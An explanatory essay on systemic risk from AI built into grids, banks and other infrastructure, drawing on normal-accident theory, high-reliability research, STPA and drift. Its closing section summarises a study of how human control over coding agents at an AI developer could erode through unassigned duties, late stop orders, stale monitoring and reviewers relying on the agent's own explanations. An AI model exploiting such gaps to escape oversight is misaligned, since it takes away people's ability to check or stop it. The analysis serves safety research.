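# Systemic Risk from AI Built into Larger Systems, and Human Intervention When They Fail

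## What it means to build AI into a larger system

Power grids, banks, hospitals, transport networks and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) models as working parts. Other parts of the system act on a model's output, and further parts act on what those parts do, so an error can spread further than a chatbot's bad answer to one person. A correct output can also cause problems if it reaches a part of the system where nobody planned for it. Engineers and social scientists studied such problems in nuclear plants, aircraft and payment systems long before machine learning was common there, and most of the terms used to describe them come from that work.

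A component is one part of a larger system. Here it usually means an AI model together with the software that connects it to the other parts. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines a model as a mathematical representation of some environment, whose parameters may come from data. The model has no effect on the world until somebody connects its output to something like a screen, a payment queue or a valve. A sociotechnical system is the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce a result none of them produces alone, such as a steady electricity supply.

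The boundary is wide because Dobbe and colleagues take from systems engineering the idea that safety is "emergent", meaning that it comes from interactions among components, which include people, procedures and supporting infrastructure. Testing a forecasting model can show an engineer how accurate it is but not whether it is safe, because that depends on who reads the forecast, what they have authority to do about it, and how much spare capacity they have when it is wrong.

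The developer makes the AI model and the deployer puts it to use in a particular setting. One company can be both, but in finance the two are often different firms. In a global survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial companies had internal workflows that run on another company's general model. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third parties supply 39% of the AI systems that British firms reported to their regulators, but 53% of those they class as highly material to their business.

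### An invented electricity company

An invented example illustrates the terms, and later sections return to it. A regional electricity company supplies about two million people. Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so generation has to match demand almost second by second. An AI demand forecaster, bought from an outside developer, predicts consumption for every half-hour of the next day. An AI dispatch optimiser uses that forecast to work out which power stations should run, and at what output, to meet demand at the lowest cost while holding some capacity in reserve. Control-room staff check and approve the resulting schedule, and can overrule it. A regulator sets the minimum reserve and reads the company's reports.

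At first both AI components only advise. Later the company lets the optimiser send small adjustments directly to the power stations while the staff watch. The company makes this change through one setting, without retraining the model.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, drew systems like this one in the 1990s as a stack of levels. From bottom to top, they are the equipment and the physical process, the operators who run the equipment, the management that plans the operators' work, the company that sets policy and budgets, the regulator, and the government. Instructions pass down through the levels. For the electricity company, a law on security of supply becomes a reserve requirement, then a budget, then a shift roster and a written procedure, and finally an operator's decision whether to throw a switch. Information passes back up as meter readings, shift logs, incident reports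 and annual reviews.

The levels work at very different speeds. Equipment reacts in fractions of a second and control-room staff in minutes, while a regulator may need months to change a rule and a parliament may need years. The developer is outside the electricity company's stack, and it may supply the same forecaster to a dozen other companies, each with its own stack.

### A wrong forecast and a blackout

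A component failure happens when one part of a system doesn't do its job, such as when a forecaster gets electricity demand badly wrong. A system failure happens when the system as a whole doesn't do its job, which for an electricity company means customers are left without power. Either kind of failure can happen without the other.

Suppose the forecaster predicts demand of 1,800 megawatts (MW) for six o'clock on a winter evening, and the company holds 150 MW in reserve. A football final that could not have been predicted from the training data pushes demand to 1,900 MW. The forecaster has failed by any standard the company would accept, but the reserve covers the missing 100 MW and no customer notices. The staff write up the failure the next morning.

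The system can also fail when the forecaster works as promised. Over the following year, its forecasts are almost always within 2% of actual demand, as its developer said they would be. Spare capacity costs money, so the company gets the regulator's permission to cut the reserve to 60 MW. One evening the forecast is again 1,800 MW, and demand is 1,836 MW, 2% higher. The wind farms deliver 40 MW less than scheduled, which is within their own tolerance. The lines from neighbouring grids are already full, so the company needs 76 MW from a reserve of 60 MW. To keep the shortfall from overloading those lines, the staff follow the written procedure and cut power to a district of about ten thousand homes.

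Every part met its specification, and the reserve would have covered either miss alone. The problem was the combination of two tolerances and a reserve figure, each chosen by different people. No test of the forecaster would have found a fault, and repairing it would not help much, because it isn't broken. The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" around unplanned combinations of small events.

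### Three meanings of systemic risk

A blackout in one district is a small system failure. Whether the danger behind it is "systemic" depends on the definition, and at least three are in use.

The oldest definition of systemic risk comes from finance. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it to studies of the 1930s bank runs, in which the failure of local banks set off failures across the financial system. One of the most cited versions, by Kaufman and Scott, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The test is how far the damage spreads, so a bank's collapse can ruin its shareholders without being systemic if other banks carry on. The 2010 EU regulation that defines the term for financial supervisors also requires that the disruption be capable of seriously harming the wider economy.

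The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(65) ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 3(64) defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread along the chain of firms that build on the model.

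Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopt this definition and note that it differs from the usage in finance. They read it as covering large-scale harm to society in general. They sorted the harms described in 86 academic papers into 13 categories, including economic disruption, pollution, warfare and the suffering of animals. The Act's preamble does list a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, which is close to the idea in finance, but as one item among many.

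Under the Act's definition, the electricity company's forecaster could help to black out a region and still carry no systemic risk, because it is a small model trained on weather records and past demand to do one job. A very large general-purpose model would be presumed to carry systemic risk even if hardly anyone had connected it to anything. Hacker and colleagues object that a threshold based on computing power can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large ones with little connection to society. The definition describes poorly how systems fail, but it may serve the article's purpose, which is to pick out which developers owe extra duties. Other parts of the Act put duties on high-risk uses.

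Hacker and colleagues propose a broader framework. They judge a risk by its scale, by whether the harm is collective and more than a sum of individual harms, by whether anyone can reverse it, and by how far complexity lets it spread unpredictably. They then look for such risks at four levels:

- A single model that very many organisations use. If a leading language model gives biased output, the bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
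- Several models that fail together, for instance because different institutions trained them on similar data and they all react to a falling market in the same way.
- A model inside a large online platform. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent in large numbers.
- A model inside an institution such as a police force or a bank. Predictive policing software can learn from biased records and then steer patrols back to the same neighbourhoods.

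The policing example shows how far this goes beyond finance. A police force that patrols according to biased records keeps working, but it does grave harm to whole communities, which is why Hacker and colleagues want the law to take that harm into account.

From here on, "systemic risk" means the risk that a failure disables all or a large part of a system, not only the part where it began. This is the meaning used in finance, applied to any kind of system. Where we use the AI Act's definition instead, we name the Act. The four levels remain useful as a list of places to look. Our definition excludes injustices on a huge scale that leave every institution intact, but it lets us ask a question we can hope to answer, which is whether a fault in one part of a grid, a payment network or a hospital can stop the rest.

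### How much AI advises and how much it acts

That question becomes more pressing as organisations let AI act as well as advise. A person decides whether to follow AI's advice, but when AI acts, that person is absent or only watches. Adoption figures often count both uses together, which makes them easy to misread.

Britain has the clearest count, and it concerns finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, published the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, and 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. DIGIT gives the breakdown for those 105 (a firm could report more than one kind of agent):

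| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

So close to half of these firms already let software act in some way, mostly in office work and programming. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The firms that answered are not a random sample, and the regulators warn against comparing the results directly with their earlier surveys.

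The worldwide picture is similar but less clear. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were still running pilots. Four of the five most common uses were in the back office. Fraud detection (57%) and credit-risk modelling (54%) are closer to a bank's core business, and a fraud model can do either kind of work, depending on whether it blocks a payment itself or queues it for a person to review.

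The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Most of the gap between this and the British 2% probably comes from the word "autonomy", which can cover anything from sending a routine email to moving a client's money. Some of it may come from differences in who answered. Figures for autonomous AI are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each survey counted as autonomy.

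The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged in November 2026 that agents still play a limited part in systemically important functions. It also warned, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The electricity company example shows the same problem. The part agents play is also growing. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

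There is no comparable count for energy, only accounts of what particular operators do, and most of those describe AI that gives advice. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts battery charge and demand from large flexible consumers, and the other flags unusual jumps in market prices. Neither tool operates grid equipment. ERCOT sees room for much more, including automation in real-time control, but considers large language models too unreliable for critical tasks without expert oversight.

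Other utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. In September 2026, New York's regulators opened an audit of AI in gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

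Protective relays have automatically disconnected faulty power lines for about a century, but they follow fixed rules that an engineer can read. In North American control rooms, certified operators still make the decisions about switching, voltage and frequency. Operators seem to expect more automation and to have mixed feelings about it. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*. The respondents regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Only 15 people responded, so the findings are suggestive at most.

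Good figures that separate AI giving advice from AI taking action are hard to find for hospitals and transport. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is becoming essential to keeping American transport safe, but this is a judgement about the trend, with no figure for the share of operators that rely on AI. The two kinds of use are easy to tell apart, though. Software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist is giving advice. A driverless taxi steers and brakes without anyone approving each move, and is probably the clearest case of automatic action in these sectors. Each taxi is also a small system, and a city's traffic can usually absorb one that stalls, much as the electricity company's old reserve absorbed one bad forecast.

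## How small faults spread through complex, tightly coupled systems

Perrow worked out his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left two valves on their pipes closed, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

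Each fault was ordinary, and the plant could have coped with any of them alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that the operators could not realistically have worked out the combination while it was happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way certain systems are put together, not because they are frequent. He compared them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

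### Complexity and coupling

Perrow described systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect each other in ways that operators did not plan for and cannot readily see. In the opposite case, which he called "linear", parts affect each other in an expected and visible order. When coupling is tight, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little of the slack or time to respond that loose coupling allows.

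A system can be high on one dimension and low on the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Assembly-line factory | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power station |

Perrow expected small faults to grow into accidents that nobody could stop in systems that combine hidden interactions with very little time to respond, such as nuclear power stations. Other systems have only one of these properties, or neither. A dam leaves little time to respond when something fails, but engineers know fairly well how its parts affect one another. In a university, a change to admissions can upset housing, teaching and research grants in unexpected ways, but most of these problems can wait until next term. On a factory line, workers can see which station has stopped, and half-finished goods can sit there until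 somebody fixes it.

Perrow classified electricity grids, like dams, as tightly coupled but fairly linear. That was reasonable in 1984. A grid with wind farms, batteries, customers who respond to prices and software that forecasts all of them has many more hidden interactions. The electricity company from the previous section therefore probably resembles a nuclear power station more than the grids Perrow described did.

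### Why Perrow thought some accidents unavoidable

A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but engineers can't test them all to find the few that aren't.

Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can fail. In 1966 a piece of metal from a safety feature came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The designers had added the feature late in the project.

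Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling place conflicting demands on organisations. Operators who face an unforeseen interaction need freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for that, so everyone must follow a drilled procedure at once. Perrow thought that no organisation could be good at both improvising and following drilled procedures.

So he concluded that better design and training would make these accidents rarer but not eliminate them, and that society should therefore choose which systems to have at all. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because one accident could kill enormous numbers of people. He recommended improving most other technologies, including chemical plants and air traffic control.

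### What AI adds to complexity

Researchers applied Perrow's ideas to AI some years before companies gave AI agents wide access to their internal systems. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that opaque, fast-acting AI was prone to the kind of accident Perrow described, and that regulators should plan for it. Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy used Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, in a guide to judging particular uses of AI, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy went further in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), predicting that algorithms would increasingly interact directly with each other and that a normal accident was only a matter of time. These papers argued mostly by analogy because there were few accidents to examine, and they are useful now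 for the mechanisms they identified.

The electricity company's forecaster illustrates two of those mechanisms. The engineers know how accurate it usually is, but because its behaviour comes from a very large number of learned parameters, they can't list in advance the conditions in which its forecast will jump. They could have listed them for an older formula based on temperature and the day of the week.

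Suppose the company also starts using the forecaster to buy gas and schedule maintenance. Perrow identified parts with several functions as a source of complexity, because one fault then appears in several places and looks like several unrelated problems. If the forecast for a cold day is too low, the company will have scheduled too little generation, bought too little gas and shut a power station for repairs that day.

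AI can also connect parts of a system that were previously separate. An AI assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more things, such as code, documents and other people's computers, but every permission also creates a route for an error or an intruder.

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, by such a route on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets (its stores of cryptocurrency) downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they put a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through several rounds of fake interviews and sent him a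 coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and within four minutes they had taken 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then took bitcoin and other currencies.

Apart from the AI tool, the thieves who hacked Binance relied on old methods, including a reused password and a permission that was too broad, according to Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. "None of it required a model", he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He called the hack the first large incident on the public record in which the attackers' route included the victim's own AI.

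It is hard to judge how much the tool mattered, because attackers with five months might well have found another way to reach those two developers. The theft was also deliberate, while Perrow wrote about accidents. But a connection that lets an intruder move from one engineer's computer to two others can just as easily carry a mistaken instruction, and people whose diagrams omit the connection won't look there for intruders or mistakes.

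### What AI does to coupling

AI tightens coupling when it removes time or slack. When the electricity company's staff approve each schedule, a strange one may be held for ten minutes while somebody telephones a power station. Staff lose that time once the optimiser sends adjustments directly. Cutting the reserve removed slack, since the old reserve would have covered both of the misses that led to the blackout.

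The same software can also loosen coupling. If the company buys the better forecaster and keeps the old reserve, it has more slack than before. If a model predicts at noon that a shortage is likely that evening, staff have six hours to arrange supplies. AI can also reduce complexity, for example by tracing hundreds of alarms to the two or three faults behind them, or by finding an unrecorded connection between systems. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, does this in a limited way with a tool that flags odd price jumps.

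Safety therefore depends largely on how the deployer uses the improvement. Greater accuracy makes the system safer if the deployer changes nothing else, but the electricity company used it to justify a smaller reserve.

### A simple model of a cascade

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part causes others to fail. Mathematicians model this with a branching process, which they also use for epidemics. One part fails. On average it causes R others to fail, each of those causes R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the original failure, is:

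1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Suppose three other parts depend on each component, and each has a 0.15 chance of failing when that component fails. Each failure then causes an average of R = 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 further failures, and the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. Doubling the number of dependents to six raises R to 0.9 and the expected total to 10, more than five times as many failures.

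| Dependents per component | Chance that each fails | R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

The number of dependents corresponds roughly to complexity, and the chance that a failure passes along each connection corresponds roughly to coupling. The last row has as many connections as the row above it, but buffers have cut that chance, so the expected total falls from 10 failures to 1.4. Hidden connections raise the total above what an engineer would expect. An engineer who knows of four dependents expects 2.5 failures, but if an AI tool has added two more without the engineer's knowledge, the correct figure is 10.

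Averages near R = 1 are also misleading. With six dependents, 38% of initial faults cause no further failure, but a few cascades are very large, so the standard deviation of the total is about 28, nearly three times the mean. A company could see dozens of small faults die out and reasonably but wrongly conclude that its system is robust. With seven dependents, R passes 1 and the formula no longer applies. About one initial fault in nine then starts a cascade that, in the model, never stops.

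Real systems break the model's assumptions in several places:

- Every part has the same chance of failing, however far the cascade has gone. On a real grid, electricity from a failed line shifts to the remaining lines and overloads them, so R rises along the way. When the engineer Ian Dobson fitted branching models to records of line outages, he found that failures tended to spread more readily after the first stage.
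- Each failure acts on fresh parts, and the supply of parts never runs out. In a company with 30 components, cascades soon reach parts that have already failed, so the formula overstates the largest ones. A part that loses two of its suppliers at once may also be far more likely to fail than one that loses either.
- Failures happen only because other failures trigger them. Twelve companies that use the same faulty forecaster can all fail on one evening without any of them affecting another.
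- Nobody intervenes. The model has no clock in it, so a cascade that takes four minutes and one that takes four days have the same R, although staff could easily interrupt the slow one.

The formula is therefore a poor way to predict how any particular grid or bank will behave. But it explains why a system can seem safe for years as its owners add connections, then behave very differently after they add a few more.

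### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

A recent failure in American aviation is a useful test of Perrow's theory because nobody has traced it to AI. If the theory is about the structure of systems, it should also fit a failure in a system of cables and routers.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, was replacing old copper lines in its communications network with optical fibre. Its contractor L3Harris had to install a new router at an airport in El Dorado, Arkansas. JC Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) reports what the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress about the installation. Technicians tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, the router again would not configure properly. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and Bedford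 said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then sent a flood of messages over the backup copper line.

It made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). The attempts overwhelmed 25-year-old routers throughout the network. Radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude, at times on both the primary and the backup lines.

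The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time. At 3:54 p.m. the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* describes this as one of the most restrictive ways to manage traffic and tells staff to look for alternatives first. Roughly 3,500 flights were in the air at the time, according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). By 7 p.m. airlines had cancelled 3,719 flights and delayed 10,218. The FAA lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. but didn't expect flights to return to normal until Sunday night, two days later, according to CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night*. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

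The FAA then switched off the new routers that it had already installed elsewhere and went back to relying on the old ones.

Much of this fits Perrow's account well. A faulty cable, a difficult installation and a set of old routers combined in a way that surprised the head of the agency, who called it "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. The backup line, meant as a safeguard, carried the flood. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times before without trouble. The companies still disagree about the cause, though both could be right. L3Harris blames an "incompatibility" between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new one, believes its router worked as the installer had configured it. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspects that fear of lawsuits is shaping the explanations, and he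 says nobody has properly explained what was different this time.

The outcome fits Perrow's chart less neatly, because the chart gives each industry a single position and coupling varied within air travel. The communications network was tightly coupled, and the fault spread across much of the country in minutes. But air travel as a whole had slack, because an aircraft at a gate can wait. Halting departures put most of the system into a safe state, and the harm took the form of cancelled and late flights. The 3,500 crews already flying could not wait, so how tight the coupling was depended on where an aircraft was at 3:54 p.m.

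### Can good organisations prevent normal accidents?

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to challenge Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, an electricity company with a nuclear power station, and the FAA's air traffic control.

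These organisations seemed to do what Perrow had thought impossible. A carrier's flight deck runs on strict rank and written procedure most of the time, but when planes are landing in quick succession, authority shifts to whoever is closest to the problem, and even a very junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, treat small errors as information, and expect people to report their own mistakes. On this view, the decision to halt all departures within half an hour showed that the organisation was working well.

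The same research gives grounds for criticising what happened earlier, because a high-reliability organisation is supposed to treat a failed installation as a warning. The FAA and its contractor had a failed installation on 21 October, and another new router, in Texas, had malfunctioned a few weeks before the ground stop. The technician was experienced, but he worked for L3Harris, and a contractor's employee at a small airport may not share the habits of a control room. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has since told Congress that his department must watch its contractors more closely.

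Perrow's side can fairly reply to the Berkeley studies that a short run of safe years proves little about rare events. An organisation that averages one major accident every ten years would still go 30 years without one about 5% of the time, by luck alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of how the US military handled nuclear weapons, and found many more near misses than the official record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off alarms at other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in jets armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove on to the runway to stop them.

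High-reliability researchers can fairly reply that the officer did stop them, and that they never claimed such organisations were perfect. But the organisations they studied had large budgets, constant practice and long experience with the same equipment. A bank that puts an AI agent into its payments department usually has less of all three, and the agent's behaviour may change when the developer updates it.

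Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors Dulac, Marais and Carroll argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be dangerous. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because software read the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and cut the engines too early. The legs and the software had both behaved as specified. The electricity company's blackout was also this kind of accident, and it doesn't fit well with Perrow's definition, which requires several failures to combine.

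Leveson and her colleagues also object that Perrow sorted whole industries when he should have looked at particular designs, and that he underrated what engineers can do apart from adding backups. They can remove a hazard, simplify a design or deliberately loosen coupling. Air traffic control already does this by keeping aircraft well apart, which in their view makes the Berkeley group's case weaker as well: its safest organisations may have had the easier systems to run. (Leveson has her own method for finding such dangers, which comes up in the next section.)

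This seems the strongest criticism of Perrow, and he could accept a good part of it. He too favoured simpler systems where people could build them, but he doubted that owners under pressure to produce would pay for them, or that anyone could find every dangerous interaction in time. Critics reply that the danger is often known. In 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation in much the same way.

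The ground stop is consistent with both positions. Network engineers have known for decades how to cap the number of connection attempts that one device may make, and a cap would probably have kept the flood of attempts in Arkansas. But someone had to think of adding one, and after 68 installations without trouble there was little reason to. The FAA is now searching the rest of its network for similar flaws. If the next large failure comes from a flaw the search found, it will support Leveson's confidence in engineering, at least for networks like this one, whereas a failure from a combination the search missed would support Perrow.

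## How errors pass through the layers of an organisation

Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, so she thinks engineers can find many dangerous interactions in advance. On her account, an accident happens when no person or safeguard keeps a process within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

### Accidents as failures of control

In a control loop, a controller acts on a process, receives feedback about the result and adjusts its next action. The controller can be a person, a piece of software or a whole organisation. It also needs a picture of the process's current state and how the process will respond, which Leveson calls the process model. If that picture is wrong, even a competent controller can take a dangerous action that seems reasonable. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) names wrong process models as a frequent cause of accidents.

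The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still flying and prevented the thrust reversers, which slow it down, from opening. The pilots assumed the reversers had opened as usual and raised the engine power to brake harder. With the reversers closed, the power drove the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

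Missing feedback can do damage too. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals survive in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots kept pressing. Adding the dip was a better remedy than retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

Thomas lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to one command at the electricity company, the order to start a reserve power station, they look like this:

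| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The optimiser leaves the station off because it reads the forecast and not current demand |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The optimiser starts a station whose power has to travel over a line that is already full |
| The controller gives a safe command too early or too late | Staff order the start at 5:50 p.m. for a 6 p.m. peak, but the station needs 20 minutes |
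| The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The optimiser shuts the station down at a brief dip in demand, just before demand rises again |

This list is the core of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards. Analysts write down the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who commands what and what information comes back. They check each command for the four unsafe forms and work out what could lead a controller to each one. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives typical causes: the controller believes something false, its rules leave out a safety requirement, or it receives wrong feedback, perhaps from a broken sensor.

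The electricity company's management is also a controller. One of its commands sets the size of the reserve, and its main feedback was the forecaster's accuracy. Management could not tell from those figures how often a 2% miss would coincide with weak wind. If the regulator approved the smaller reserve on the same figures, it lacked the same information.

Correct feedback can also arrive too late. Suppose the wind farms start to fall short at 5:30 p.m. The control-room screen updates every five minutes, staff take ten minutes to agree on what to do, and the reserve station needs 20 minutes to start. The power arrives at 6:05 p.m., five minutes after the peak, although nobody was slow by their own standards. A command helps only if

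time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until harm

A regulator that reads an annual report may learn in spring that the company ran short of reserve all winter.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software, at lower cost. They developed the method and teach it, so this is not neutral evidence. STPA lists dangers without estimating how likely each one is, and a company with a limited budget still has to choose which ones to address.

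### Drift under pressure

Controls that work at first can weaken over time. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as having three limits. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move work towards the third limit. People notice costs and tiredness every day but seldom notice how near that limit is. Having several safeguards makes it even harder to notice, because removing one has no immediate effect.

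Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's equipment, loading, passenger numbers, berth and timetable. Different departments had made these decisions, mostly to save time or money, and none could see how the others' decisions had affected the margin of safety.

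At the electricity company, drift might take the form of small cuts to the reserve. If management cuts it by 10 MW each quarter, the reserve will fall from 150 MW to 60 MW in a little over two years. When nothing goes wrong after a cut, management takes that as evidence that the next one is safe. Meanwhile, the staff who once checked every line of the schedule may have started approving it at a glance.

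Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would solve the problem, because people under pressure tend to use them up. He thought safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the effort. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. The electricity company could show on the control-room screen how much reserve would be left if the demand and wind forecasts both missed by their full tolerance. On the evening of the blackout, that figure would have been minus 16 MW.

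The theory of drift is hard to test. Almost any series of decisions that ends in an accident looks like drift in hindsight, and nobody holds an inquiry into companies that cut their safety margins without having an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the pattern in a computer simulation, but the simulation is based on Rasmussen's own description, so it shows that his account is consistent without showing that drift is common.

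### Coding agents inside an AI developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three system-safety methods to a generic company that builds advanced AI and lets AI agents write much of its code. They wanted to know whether people there might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time. They based the company mainly on what leading developers publish, and assumed it already had reasonable safeguards, including restricted access, monitoring and human review.

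System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way of checking a plan for missing parts. The researchers used it to analyse the published safety frameworks as a design and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The frameworks describe four duties but assign them to nobody: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. They name someone who can widen a model's use early, but nobody who can narrow it again.

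The researchers used STPA to examine commands such as the order to stop an agent. A correct order can still come after the damage if the warning waits in a queue or the company's approval procedure takes too long. Testing the model alone would not reveal either delay.

The researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study everyday variation in work when every control functions, and described a gradual loosening of those controls. The same policies govern the programmers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster weakens all of them together. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the amount of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. A new model can also be deployed overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its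 code, which makes their check less independent.

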